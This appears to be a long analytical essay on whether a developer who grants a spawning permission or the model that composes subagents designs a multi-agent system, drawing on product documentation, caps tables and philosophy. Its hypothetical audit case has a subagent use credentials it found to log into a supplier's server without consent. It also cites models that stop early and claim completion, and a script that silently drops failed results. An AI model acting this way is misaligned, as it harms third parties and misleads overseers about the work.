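# Who designs an agent that spawns its own workers: the developer who permits it or the model that composes it

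## What a spawning permission is and why its authorship is disputed

A spawning permission is a setting, or access to a tool, that lets a language model start other instances of a language model while it works on a task. By late 2026 several coding assistants and programming interfaces offered one. The model that a person talks to splits a job into parts, writes instructions for each, gives them to new instances and combines the results. The instance that splits the job is called the orchestrator, and the instances it starts are called subagents, or workers. Each subagent has its own instructions, tools and context (the text a model works from when it produces its next output).

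The harness is ordinary software that runs around all of them, carries out the models' requests and enforces caps on them: how many workers may run at once, how many layers of workers may exist below the main instance (the depth), which tools they get and how much they may spend. A developer who configures a product for some purpose sets these caps or keeps the defaults chosen by the vendor, which supplies the harness. Within the caps, the model decides which workers to create for the task at hand, what instructions to give each one and how their results flow. This arrangement, called the composition, lasts for one run, and a second run of the same task may produce a different one.

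The dispute is about who designed the set of workers. A developer who grants the permission knows that workers will exist and sets limits on them, but the model chooses the workers and writes their tasks. The model can do this only because somebody gave it the tool. Some legal and policy rules depend on what a person intended or knew when building a system. Under those rules, it matters whether setting the limits counts as building the workers that the model creates within them.

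### One spawn, step by step

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the company's coding assistant Claude Code, covers the whole sequence as of 23 November 2026.

A developer can define worker types before any task arrives, each in a small text file. The file must give a name and a description of when to use the type, and it can also specify a list of tools, a model and a maximum number of turns. The rest of the file becomes the worker's system prompt, its standing instructions. The descriptions go into the orchestrator's context, and the model uses them to decide when to delegate. A developer who writes no definitions still gets workers, because Anthropic ships several types with the product, including a read-only explorer and a general-purpose worker with every tool available to subagents.

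A spawn starts with a tool call, which is structured output that the harness treats as a request to run something. In Claude Code, the tool is called Agent. The call specifies a worker type and includes the text of the task. The orchestrator may also use the call to choose the worker's model. That choice overrides the one in the developer's file, unless a separate setting forces every worker to use the same model.

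The harness also caps how deep the layers of workers can go and how many workers can run at once. It limits depth by not giving the Agent tool to workers on the lowest permitted layer, so they have to do the job themselves. It limits the number of workers by refusing calls. If 20 workers are already running, the next call returns an error and an instruction not to retry. Spawning works again once the count falls, and this check doesn't apply to some kinds of run.

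If the call passes, the harness starts the new instance with a fresh context. The worker receives neither the conversation so far nor the files the orchestrator has read. It receives the system prompt for its type, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state and a delegation message. Anthropic writes that "Claude composes a delegation message that summarizes the task". This message is the only part of the worker's input written for the specific task. Even when the user picks a worker by name, the orchestrator writes the message, so the worker normally receives the user's request only as the orchestrator restates it. The exception is a fork, a kind of worker that inherits the entire conversation.

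The worker then reads files, searches and issues commands, and the harness applies its permission rules to each call, sometimes by showing the user an approval prompt. Claude Code removes every worker's tool for asking the user questions, so a worker that finds its task ambiguous can only report the ambiguity back or resolve it alone.

When the worker stops, its final output goes back to the orchestrator as a report, while the searches and commands behind it stay in the worker's transcript. The harness scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages, then delivers it with a header noting that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. After reading the report, the orchestrator may start another worker, resume the same one with a follow-up, or answer the user.

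OpenAI runs much the same sequence on its own servers for developers who use its API (a beta feature as of 22 November 2026), with two differences relevant to authorship. First, OpenAI adds its own instructions to the orchestrator and every worker, telling them among other things that they can spawn workers. The developer can add to these instructions but cannot edit or remove them. Second, the delegation message is encrypted in the spawn record that the developer's application receives. The developer can see that a worker started and what it was named, but cannot read in that record what the orchestrator told it to do.

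### What a developer can fix

Products differ widely in what they let a developer settle in advance, and they change quickly, as OpenAI's coding assistant Codex has. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a concepts page from May 2026, defines a subagent as "a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task". A reference page from the following month, also titled *Subagents*, gives default values for depth and number. A later Chinese version, online on 3 September, lists a different set of settings. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, allows deeper nesting by default than any of these except OpenAI's programming interface, which has no fixed depth limit. OpenClaw's values come from its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* as of 25 October 2026.

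| Product, vendor and date | Depth below the main instance | Workers at one time | Total over a session | Worker types and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic, 23 November 2026 | 3 layers by default, adjustable | 20 by default, adjustable | No limit | Tool list for each type; allowlist of types for the main agent |
| Codex, OpenAI, 17 June 2026 | 1 by default, adjustable | 6 open threads by default, adjustable | None listed | Workers inherit the session's sandbox; a type can have its own, such as read-only |
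| Codex, OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | No setting listed | Adjustable, default not stated | None listed | As in June |
| Programming interface, OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 by default, no fixed upper bound | No fixed limit | All agents share the tools of the request |
| OpenClaw, OpenClaw, 25 October 2026 | 5 by default, range 1 to 5 | 5 active children per agent session; 8 concurrent child runs per spawning session | None listed | Workers inherit tool policy; allowlist of target agents |

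The September page for Codex doesn't mention a depth setting. OpenAI may have removed the cap, fixed its value, or documented the setting elsewhere.

The numbers are less comparable than they look, because vendors count different things. The 20 in Claude Code covers a whole session. The five in OpenClaw applies to each parent separately, and OpenClaw gives every nested orchestrator its own execution budget, so that its children take no slots from the session at the top. If every agent above the lowest layer used its full allowance, the default settings would admit

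5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

workers at once, before the machine or the bill put a stop to it. No sensible task needs that, and it is a ceiling rather than a forecast. But a developer who reads "five children" and thinks of five workers has misjudged what the setting permits by almost three orders of magnitude. OpenAI had this sort of growth in mind in June when it advised Codex users to keep the depth at 1. Raising it, OpenAI warned, "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out": each worker reads an instruction to delegate widely, and each follows it.

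A cap on simultaneous workers also does not limit the total number. Each worker that finishes frees a slot for another, so a long Claude Code session can use any number of workers without ever running more than 20 at once.

A developer can list in the main agent's definition the types of worker it may start, such as "worker" and "researcher", and the harness will block any other type. According to Anthropic, this allowlist applies only to an agent that runs as the main thread of a session. If a worker's own definition contains such a list, the harness ignores the list but still lets the worker spawn others. With a depth of 1 this makes no difference, because workers can't start other workers. With the default of three layers, the developer's list restricts only the first layer, and the types available below it depend on what the general settings forbid.

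Developers can also control a worker's tools more or less precisely. A developer can give a worker type three tools and deny it the rest, and for a tool such as reading a file, the consequences are fairly easy to foresee. They are harder to foresee for a shell, which runs whatever command the worker types. Claude Code lets developers add rules that block particular commands, or a hook, a small script that inspects a command before it runs and can stop it. Anthropic gives the example of a worker with shell access whose hook rejects any database command that writes data. A developer who adds such a hook has made a fairly exact decision about what the worker can do, while one who grants the shell without restrictions has decided only that the worker can run commands.

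Products also differ in who decides whether to spawn workers at all. In May and June 2026, Codex started workers only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, according to OpenAI, the local version of Codex would also do so when a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) called for delegation, and ChatGPT Work, a sister product, could delegate unasked at its highest setting, Ultra, if parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. Claude Code lets the model decide by default. Developers can encourage or restrict spawning through their instructions. Anthropic suggests putting "use proactively" in a worker type's description to encourage delegation, and OpenAI offers sample wording that forbids spawning unless the user requests it. Two developers who set the same numerical caps may therefore give the model very different amounts of discretion.

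### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their steps

When a program calls a language model five times in a set order, whoever wrote the program designed the sequence. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that Anthropic published in December 2024, centres on the distinction between workflows like this one and agents. Code written beforehand determines which model calls happen in a workflow and in what order, whereas an agent's model directs its own process and use of tools, working out the path as it goes.

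One of the workflows in that guide, "orchestrator-workers", already did not fit the division neatly. In it, one model breaks a task down, passes the pieces to other model calls and combines the results. The developer wrote the loop, but the model determined the pieces, because nobody could say in advance, for example, which files a given change to a codebase would touch. With a spawning permission, the developer switches this pattern on instead of programming it. OpenAI lists as one benefit of its version that the root agent coordinates the others "without requiring your application to implement orchestration". The company recommends a single agent when a developer needs "a fixed, deterministic execution graph", meaning steps and connections that stay the same on every run.

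Spawning does not always leave the composition to the model. As of June 2026, Codex had an experimental tool that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet. OpenAI suggests it for repeated audits, such as reviewing one software package per row. The user supplies the file and a task template, with gaps that the harness fills from the columns, and can specify the exact fields that each worker must return. If the user provides all of this, the model has hardly anything left to compose, because the file fixes the number of workers and the template fixes what each one reads. The workers still choose their own steps within a row.

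OpenAI's sample prompt for a code review is a middle case. The user asks Codex for three subagents, one for security risks, one for gaps in the tests and one for maintainability, and tells it to wait for all of them and summarise the findings by category. A person has chosen the number of subagents, how the work is divided and what happens to the results, while the model writes the delegation messages. The far end is a request such as "find out why the build is slow", given to an assistant that may spawn subagents when it sees fit, where the person has chosen none of these things.

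All of these runs can happen under the same permission and caps, so the developer's configuration alone does not determine whether a run resembles a workflow or an agent. That also depends on the request and on what the model does with it. The distinction is even less clear when the model itself writes the program that starts the workers.

### The older dispute about deliberate and accidental agents

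Before these products existed, people writing about AI had already asked whether anyone has to decide to build an agent. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on what he called comprehensive AI services. Much of the earlier work assumed that a very capable system would be a single agent pursuing its own goals over long periods. Drexler described another route, in which developers build services that each perform a bounded task and deliver a result, such as a translation or a circuit design. As AI takes over more of the research that produces these services, the collection grows to cover whatever tasks people want done, including making new services. This provides general capability without a general agent. Drexler did not claim that nobody would build a unified agent, but on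 his account builders could choose whether to do so, because growing capability does not require it.

The reply is that agency can arise from combined services without anyone choosing it. If engineers connect a service that makes plans, another that carries out steps and a third that checks results, so that a failed check leads to a new plan, the whole system will keep working towards an outcome in a way that none of its parts does. The engineers may have wanted only a faster product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this worry before Drexler's report. He argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that software which searches for solutions in a sufficiently sophisticated way may begin to look less like a tool and more like an agent, whatever its makers intended. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued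 that systems that act for themselves will outperform those that only advise, and that competition will favour them. On this view, builders still choose whether to make an agent, but they may not be very free to refuse.

Drexler and the first kind of critic disagree partly about how to count decisions. Somebody connected the planner to the executor, and a defender of Drexler can call that the decision to build an agent. A critic will answer that each person decided on only one link and nobody decided on the whole. The two sides can keep disagreeing even if both have the facts about the system right.

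Spawning by permission fits neither description neatly. Its workers look rather like Drexler's services in that each takes a delimited task, returns a report and stops. A person also chose to allow their combination, in OpenAI's interface by setting a single value to true, but left a model to choose which combinations to make. Drexler saw combining services as an option for builders, and he had in mind people and institutions who know roughly what they are assembling.

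The picture of accidental agency, in which an agent appears because nobody was thinking about the whole, fits no better. Vendors of spawning tools have thought about the whole at some length. They ship the tool for combining instances, set a default depth and warn about fan-out, so it would be odd to call the existence of a composition an accident. The particular composition is harder to classify, since it may be one that no one foresaw or would have picked.

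The orchestrator is already an agent before it starts its first worker, and people deliberately trained and deployed it. That answers the old question of whether anyone intended an agent to exist, but it leaves open who designed the larger system that the orchestrator and its workers form.

### The audit example

In a hypothetical case, a software firm configures a code-auditing assistant using a model that another company trained. The firm grants a spawning permission with a cap of six workers in total and a depth of 1, which means workers cannot start their own workers. It defines three worker types, all with shell access. One reads source code, one looks up known flaws in the software libraries a project uses, and one runs tests.

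Existing tools support most of this configuration. In Claude Code, for example, the firm would set the depth variable to 1, run the assistant as the main agent with an allowlist of its three types, and include the shell in each type's tools. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of spawns in a session, so to enforce the cap of six, the firm would have to add a check to the harness that counts spawns and refuses the seventh.

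A user asks the assistant to check a supplier's exposure. This could mean at least two things: checking the user's own code for weaknesses where it relies on the supplier, or finding out how open the supplier's systems are to attack. The model starts three workers, one of each type. In its delegation messages, it tells the first to trace every place where the code connects to the supplier, the second to look for known flaws in the supplier's library, and the third, the tester, to find out what the supplier's server exposes.

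The tester searches the repository and finds a username and password for the supplier's server in an old configuration file. It tries them from the shell and logs in to a machine belonging to a company that never agreed to an audit. It lists some directories, stops and reports that the supplier's server accepts outdated credentials. The orchestrator includes this in the audit as a high-severity finding.

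The workers in this case stayed within every cap. There were three of them, fewer than the six allowed, their types were on the list, none of them spawned others, and they were allowed to use the shell. No one told them to log in, either. Neither the firm's definitions nor the user's request mentions it, and a cautious tester could have done the task in the delegation message from outside, by checking which services respond.

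There are four candidates for the authorship of this composition:

- the developer, meaning the firm that granted the permission, wrote the worker types and set the caps;
- the model, which chose three workers and wrote a task for each;
- the trainer, meaning the company whose training made the model inclined to split up work and gave it its habits in doing so;
- the person who approved the plan, if the assistant displayed one before the workers started and somebody accepted it.

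One firm may fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also supplies the Claude Code harness, so a business that uses Claude Code unmodified has Anthropic as both trainer and vendor. Defaults also make the roles harder to separate. If the firm in the example had left the depth at the default of three, Anthropic would have chosen the number, and it would have been the firm's choice only in the sense that the firm did not change it.

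It also helps to distinguish the composition, which consists of three workers, their tasks and the route by which their reports come back, from the login, which one of those workers performed during its task. A person could have designed the whole arrangement, including every word of the delegation messages, without having designed the login. The supplier might also have a complaint against someone who designed neither.

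## The case that the developer who grants the permission designs the agent

Of the four candidates in the audit example, the developer has the most obvious claim. The firm allowed spawning, wrote three worker types and decided how many workers could exist, all before any user typed a request. The argument for calling it the designer runs roughly like this:

1. Without the grant, the model could not have started workers, so no composition would exist.
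2. The developer made the grant in order to get compositions.
3. By choosing the caps, the developer judged which compositions were acceptable.
4. So the developer intended a composition of the kind that resulted, though not that particular one.

The conclusion that the developer designed the agent also assumes that intending a kind of thing and setting its limits counts as designing the things of that kind. That isn't always true, since the inventor of a card game designed the game but none of the hands that people play. If "the agent" means the assistant together with its permission, the developer seems to have designed it, as the inventor designed the game. If it means the three workers that ran on one afternoon, the developer's claim is much weaker.

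The fact that the composition depends on the developer's permission gives the case little support by itself, because the composition also depends on the trainer, the user's request and the electricity supply. Nor is the dependence strictly true where the model has a shell. Claude Code can run from a single command with no person present, and Anthropic (2026), in the product's release notes, mentions sessions that start this way inside other sessions. A model with a shell and working credentials could therefore start another instance without the spawning tool.

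The purpose of the permission is a stronger argument. A developer might grant shell access for many reasons, but a tool that starts workers has only one use. Vendors are also open about what they expect people to do with it. Anthropic's manual, for example, describes a reviewing subagent that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. A developer who knowingly turns on such a feature wants the model to compose workers, even if they have no view about which ones.

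### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that autonomy is separate from capability, it describes one agent at each level, with the same model, tools, computer and request (a question about the economic effects of generative AI in the United States). At the lowest level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At the highest, the agent plans, analyses data and writes the report by itself, while the user can only read the logs or hit an emergency switch. The agent's capability is the same at both levels, so the difference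 must come from what the developer decided.

Feng and colleagues say only that autonomy "can be" a deliberate design decision, which allows for developers who never made one. Their definition also includes the idea of design, so we can't use it to decide whether a developer who gave autonomy no thought designed anything.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends partly on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A spawning permission adds a tool, so it primarily increases agency. How much autonomy the workers have is a separate question. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, as the "user", so the tester's user is the orchestrator. A developer may have thought carefully about how often the assistant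 should consult a person without considering how often a worker should consult the orchestrator.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A third party would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. An orchestrator writes new prompts for its workers on every run, so the certificate must either cover all those prompts in advance or lapse when the orchestrator spawns its first worker. The argument that the developer designs the agent by granting permission depends on the certificate covering the prompts in advance, which makes the developer responsible for a whole family of agents.

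*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts Feng and colleagues' proposal with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which higher levels of autonomy become available as systems grow more capable. Some usage data support treating autonomy and capability separately. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas greater capability alone should have produced jumps. But Anthropic's suggested explanations include users coming to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, as well as improvements to the product. If that's right, users partly determine how autonomous an agent is in practice, and the level a developer sets is closer to an upper limit.

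Evaluators who look for autonomy in the developer's code assume that the developer designs the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot that rated several applications this way, using a taxonomy based on AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems. Feng and colleagues reply that inspection is cheap but misses how the agent and its user interact. When an agent can spawn workers, an inspector can find the permission and the caps in the configuration but also misses the delegation messages, which have not been written yet.

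A company can also make the decision formally. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure developed at ExxonMobil that scores what a system can do and what the company will allow it to do on separate scales. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets an upper bound, and then choose an allowed level based on impact, reversibility and who will be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the system goes back for redesign. In an organisation that works like this, the caps on an agent reflect somebody's judgement, which is recorded on a form.

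### Intending a kind without choosing the instance

Saying that the developer intended the kind but not the instance can sound like a dodge, but it describes something normal on a well-known account of intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger plans, which are usually partial. Someone who decides on Monday to visit a friend in another city on Friday intends the trip even if they haven't yet chosen between the train and the car. The intention already gives them a problem to solve later (how to get there) and rules out options that don't fit, such as accepting a dinner invitation at home for Friday night.

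A developer's grant is incomplete in much the same way. The firm in the audit example has decided that several workers will share an audit but not who does what, and its caps rule out some ways of filling in those details. On Bratman's account, these gaps are not evidence that the firm lacked an intention, because intentions normally leave some details open.

The fit is imperfect, though, because in Bratman's central cases the same person makes and completes the plan. When the traveller picks the train, they can check that choice against everything else they care about, including things they have never said. An orchestrator completing the firm's plan has only the firm's instructions, the user's request and whatever it acquired in training. The firm presumably intends not to break into other companies' computers, but if it never wrote that down, the intention may not affect how the model completes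 the plan.

Bratman's account therefore supports the claim that the firm intended some composition, but gives much less support to the claim that it intended the particular one the model produced. Bratman also distinguishes intending a result from expecting it, so a developer who foresees that workers will sometimes do strange things doesn't thereby intend those things.

### The record of changes to Claude Code's limits

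Anthropic appears to have revisited its limits in the summer of 2026 rather than setting them once and forgetting them. This makes it easier to believe that vendors' limits express a judgement.

Until June, a Claude Code subagent could not start another. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a guide from a company that sells add-ons for the product, quotes the old documentation, which gave preventing infinite nesting as a reason. Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, a release note dated 10 June, announced nesting up to five levels. Boris Cherny of Anthropic described the cap as "depth=5 to start" and asked for feedback. He said the motive was to manage context better, since a subagent can pass messy work to a subagent of its own and keep only the answer. Anthropic's product digest for that week (2026) added that the cap was there "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

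The number did not last long.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Reason in the release notes or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Workers can start workers, up to five levels | Context management; the cap prevents runaway trees |
| 17 July | New limit of 200 spawns per session | To stop runaway delegation loops |
| 21 July | New limit of 20 workers at once | So that one message can't start an unbounded number |
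| 21 July | Nesting off by default, with a variable to turn it on | None |
| 24 July | Nesting on by default, to three layers | None |
| 7 August | Limit of 200 spawns removed | Long sessions no longer refuse new workers |

The dates from July onwards come from Anthropic's release notes. In about six weeks the default went from five levels to one and then to three, and it was still three in late November. People at Anthropic were plainly trying values, watching what happened and changing them, which is a large part of what designers do. This is good evidence that someone shapes the kind of agent that spawning produces.

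It is weaker evidence that the caps separate acceptable compositions from unacceptable ones, because nearly all the reasons in the table concern quantity. In June, OpenAI gave similar reasons for recommending a depth of 1 in Codex, citing token use, delay and the load on the user's machine. None of these reasons concerns what workers may do to people outside the conversation. A composition of three workers could break into a server without exceeding any numerical limit that either company has published. A tool list comes closer to a judgement about content, since a developer who makes a worker read-only has ruled out a type of action.

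OpenAI warned that a cap on open threads does not remove "the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion". A developer who reads this and raises the depth anyway has accepted being less able to predict what the model will build. It is then harder for them to claim to be surprised later, but also harder to say that they designed the result, because a designer normally has some idea of what the result will be.

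The harness also did not always enforce what Anthropic had decided. Matins (2026), an unofficial digest of the release notes, lists a mid-June fix for foreground subagents (those the main conversation waits for), which had been able to nest without limit. For a few days before the fix, a chain of nine workers could have formed, although Anthropic had announced a maximum of five and nobody had judged such a chain acceptable. The argument from the grant depends on the unstated assumption that the software enforces the developer's judgement, and during those days it did not.

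### Enabling someone else's project

Giving permission and setting limits are not enough to make someone a designer. A landlord who lets a shop knows that the tenant will run some business there, and may exclude a few kinds, such as a nightclub, but nobody says that the landlord designed the bakery that opens.

The obvious reply is that a landlord and a developer give permission for different reasons. The landlord wants rent and gets the same amount whether the tenant sells bread or shoes. The developer wants what the workers produce, because that is the product. A developer is more like an employer who sets up a department, fixes the headcount at six, writes three job descriptions and leaves a manager to fill the posts and assign the work. Most people would say that the employer designed the department, though not the daily assignments, which the manager made.

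Unlike landlords, vendors also direct how their permission is used. In early July Anthropic changed Claude Code so that workers became less likely to pass their entire task on to another worker. *Claude Code 2.1.215* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) reports that later that month Anthropic instructed Claude to keep small jobs in the main instance, not to start workers unless the user asked for them or named a type, and not to treat a request to be thorough as a reason to divide a task among several workers. Such direction gives the vendor a fairly good claim to have shaped the agent.

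The objection is therefore strongest against a developer who turns on a single setting, defines no worker types and writes no instructions about delegation. Even that developer has a stake in the output that the landlord lacks, but they have contributed hardly anything to its form. The comparison with the landlord weakens as a developer writes more about who the workers are and when to use them.

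### Developers who inherit the defaults

Claude Code comes with spawning turned on and with ready-made worker types, so a business can build on it without knowing that subagents exist. If a business installed it on 1 June 2026, accepted every update and never changed a setting, its workers could not start workers of their own until 10 June, when they became able to form chains of five. They lost the ability on 21 July and regained it on 24 July, with a limit of three. What the agent was permitted to do changed three times in under two months, without anyone at the business deciding on the changes.

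For part of that time, the business had little control over the depth cap. In June, Claude Fast could find no setting to raise, lower or disable it, and the variable for changing the depth did not appear in the release notes until 21 July.

For some developers, leaving a default alone is itself a choice. A developer who read OpenAI's advice about recursion and kept the depth at 1 chose that value as surely as if they had typed it in. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) listed the loss of nesting in July as a breaking change, meaning one that can stop existing setups from working. Anyone who relied on nesting that week had to set the variable by hand, which left clear evidence of what they wanted.

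The answer doesn't work for a developer who never knew the setting existed. Perhaps they should have known, but failing to look into something is different from judging it acceptable, and the argument from the grant depends on the developer having made that judgment.

A better response is to attribute the choice to whoever made it. Anthropic chose the default of three layers, so the default has an author even when the business that relies on it has done nothing. But a vendor's intentions are very general. Anthropic intended to let people using Claude Code have work divided among nested workers. It did not intend a code audit, let alone an audit of this supplier. The vendor's intention covers a wider range of compositions than the product builder's, so it is less informative to say that a given composition falls under it.

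How much this matters depends on how many developers keep the default settings, which the vendors could probably determine from their usage data. If almost everybody keeps them, the argument from the grant mainly concerns a handful of vendors.

### Several people called "the developer"

Even where somebody did choose, it may be hard to say who. Claude Code accepts worker definitions from five places: an organisation's managed settings, a flag at launch, the project's folder, the user's own folder and installed plugins. When two definitions have the same name, the harness uses the one whose source comes first in this list. A firm could write a cautious worker called "tester", and an administrator at a client could deploy another "tester" with more tools. The orchestrator would still call "tester", but it would get the administrator's version.

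Users can also change a worker's settings mid-session. In Codex, as of June 2026, the sandboxing and approval choices a user made during a session carried over to new workers, even if a worker's own file set different defaults. A worker whose developer wrote strict defaults might therefore run with looser settings that the user chose before it was spawned.

In discussing safeguards, Anthropic says that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, so a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefits of good training. Different people may control these four components.

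One can reply that people who share the design of something still design it. An architect, a structural engineer and a client may all shape a building, and people can still say who was responsible for the staircase. Responsibility for a single setting in an agent can be traced the same way. Somebody chose the depth setting that applied to this run, or could have changed it and didn't.

It works less well when the trouble comes from a combination. Suppose the vendor's default allows three layers, a plugin's author supplied a worker with a shell, and the user relaxed the approval rules to save time. Each choice may have been sensible, but nobody considered them together. The old complaint against Drexler applies here too, that people can decide on every link without anyone deciding on the whole. Zheng and colleagues address this by having the deploying organisation assess the model, harness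 and surroundings as one system and accept a level of accountability for it. That makes someone answerable for the combination, but it doesn't settle whether they designed it, because an organisation can accept accountability for arrangements it did not think up.

### The firm's share of the audit

The firm in the audit example is a nearly ideal case for the argument from the grant. It set its own limits instead of inheriting them, and it wrote the worker types because it wanted audits divided among them. When the model starts one worker of each type, the firm gets roughly the arrangement it could have planned beforehand.

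The tasks are less closely tied to the firm's choices. The model decided what the user's ambiguous request meant when it directed the tester to the supplier's server. The firm knew little more than that there would be instructions of some sort.

Whether the firm intended the login depends on how one describes what it intended. The login fits the description "up to six workers using a shell to look for weaknesses" but not "auditing with the consent of whoever owns the system". If asked afterwards, the firm would certainly offer the narrower description, perhaps sincerely, but what it did beforehand is better evidence. It gave the tester a shell and, as far as the example goes, no rule about which machines its commands could reach or what to do with passwords it found. If the firm had discussed outside systems and left the shell unrestricted because some clients want their suppliers probed,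 the login would be quite close to what it intended. If the subject never came up, the login resulted from a gap the firm left in the design.

Zheng and colleagues describe five levels, and systems like this fit the second highest, where people set goals and constraints in advance and no longer approve individual steps. They expect failures at that level to come more often from errors of design or specification than from mistakes in execution. The missing rule about outside machines seems to be such an error, and it is worse because its effects are hard to reverse. A developer can undo a bad change to a code repository, but not an entry into another company's server. Still, making a design error is different from designing its result, and it would be strange to say that an architect who left the railing off a balcony designed someone's fall from it.

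## The case that the model composes the agent at runtime

When the firm in the audit example set up its assistant, it couldn't decide how to divide any particular audit, because it didn't know what anyone would ask for. The user asked only for a check of a supplier's exposure, so during the run the model decided whether to delegate, how many workers to start, what to tell each of them and how to combine their reports. The case for the model is that making these decisions amounts to composing the agent, and that the firm's earlier permission is only one of the conditions under which the model did so.

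The firm may have intended some composition or other, but the same configuration yields very different ones, perhaps a single worker for one request and six for the next. Since the configuration is the same both times, it can't explain the difference. The requests explain part of it, but a vague request leaves most of the arrangement open, and the model fills in the rest in a way that more or less suits the task.

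Differences between two runs of the *same* request are weaker evidence. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs may differ only by chance, and it would be odd to treat a chance difference as the model's design decision.

### Scripts that a model writes

The argument is strongest for dynamic workflows, a feature that Anthropic added to Claude Code in late May 2026. A user describes a task, Claude writes a JavaScript program for it, and the harness runs the program in the background. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, gives the scale as tens to hundreds of parallel workers in one session. Most of the composition is in one file, whereas ordinary spawning spreads it over a series of tool calls. The harness saves the script of every run, so a person can read it, compare it with an earlier one, or edit it and have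 Claude run it again.

Anthropic's manual page for the feature, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, compares four ways of doing a large job by who holds the plan. The entries below describe Claude Code as of version 2.1.271 or shortly after.

| Way of working | What settles the next step | Where interim results go | What someone can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents | Claude, turn by turn | Claude's context | The worker's definition |
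| Skills | Claude, following the written instructions | Claude's context | The instructions |
| Agent teams | A lead agent, turn by turn | A shared task list | The team's definition |
| Workflows | The script | Variables in the script | The whole orchestration |

In the first three rows, a model remains the orchestrator and chooses each step as it goes. In the last row, the script contains the loops and branches, and only the final answer enters Claude's context.

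A script determines what runs next in a workflow, but whoever wrote the script made the plan. For a workflow made for the task at hand, that was Claude. The model has less discretion while such a workflow runs than it has during ordinary spawning because it already made its choices when it wrote the script.

### A short script, line by line

Anthropic illustrates what Claude generates with a four-statement script that finds missing authentication checks in a web application's route handlers, the code that answers requests to particular addresses.

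The first statement is a block called `meta`, which contains a name, "audit-routes", and a one-line description. It starts no workers.

The second calls `agent()`, a function that starts one worker, with instructions to list every TypeScript file in the route handlers folder. The call includes a schema, a formal description of the answer's required format, so the worker has to return a list of file names instead of prose. The script waits for the list and stores it as `found`.

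The third statement passes the list to `pipeline()`, which starts one worker per item. Each worker receives the same instruction to audit a file for missing authentication checks, but with a different file name. The script labels each worker with its file name and stores the results as `audits`.

The fourth removes the empty results and returns the rest. A result is empty if someone stopped the worker or the worker hit an error it couldn't recover from.

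This script doesn't set the number of workers. Claude wrote a rule that creates one worker to list the files in a folder and another for each file the first one reports, so a folder with 12 files produces 13 workers and a folder with 300 produces 301. In this respect Claude's position resembles the developer's, since it chose a kind of arrangement without knowing the particular one that would result. But Claude decided far more than a developer who sets a cap does, including the wording of each worker's task.

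Even the script's last line involves an important decision. If the worker for one file fails, the script drops that file from the results, and a reader of the final list could think the audit was complete. A careful programmer might have reported the missing file. When people call a program well or badly designed, they normally have small, easily missed choices like this in mind.

Once it is running, the script is a workflow, not an agent, as Anthropic's 2024 guide defines those terms. If a human programmer had written its four statements, the programmer would clearly count as the designer of the arrangement. The text is the same when Claude writes it, so anyone who denies that Claude designed the arrangement has to explain why the writer's identity matters.

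The harness also distinguishes the workers' tasks from the user's words. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the classifier does not count a prompt from a script as a user request, because the harness marks it as text the script computed. This rule is evidence against the idea that the model merely passes along the user's instructions, though it can't settle authorship because it is about permission.

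### A harness for one task

Developers could already coordinate several instances of Claude Code with programs of their own. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), two of the company's engineers, Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, call these static workflows and say that they tend to be generic because they have to work for every edge case. With dynamic workflows and the model Claude Opus 4.8, they write, Claude can produce a harness "tailor-made for your use case". (They use "harness" loosely here. The script runs inside Claude Code's own harness, which still applies its permission rules to every worker.)

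Nearly the whole argument for the model as designer is that a developer who writes a static workflow has to imagine the tasks it will be used for, whereas Claude writes its script with the actual task in front of it. The script may also set which model each worker uses and whether a worker gets its own copy of the files.

The engineers' reasons for the feature complicate the claim that the model composes the agent, because they are a designer's reasons. Shihipar and Bidasaria list three ways a model can fail when it works for a long time in one context. It may stop early and declare the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when judging them. It may also lose track of the original goal as the harness summarises earlier work to save space. Separate workers with narrow tasks counteract all three failures.

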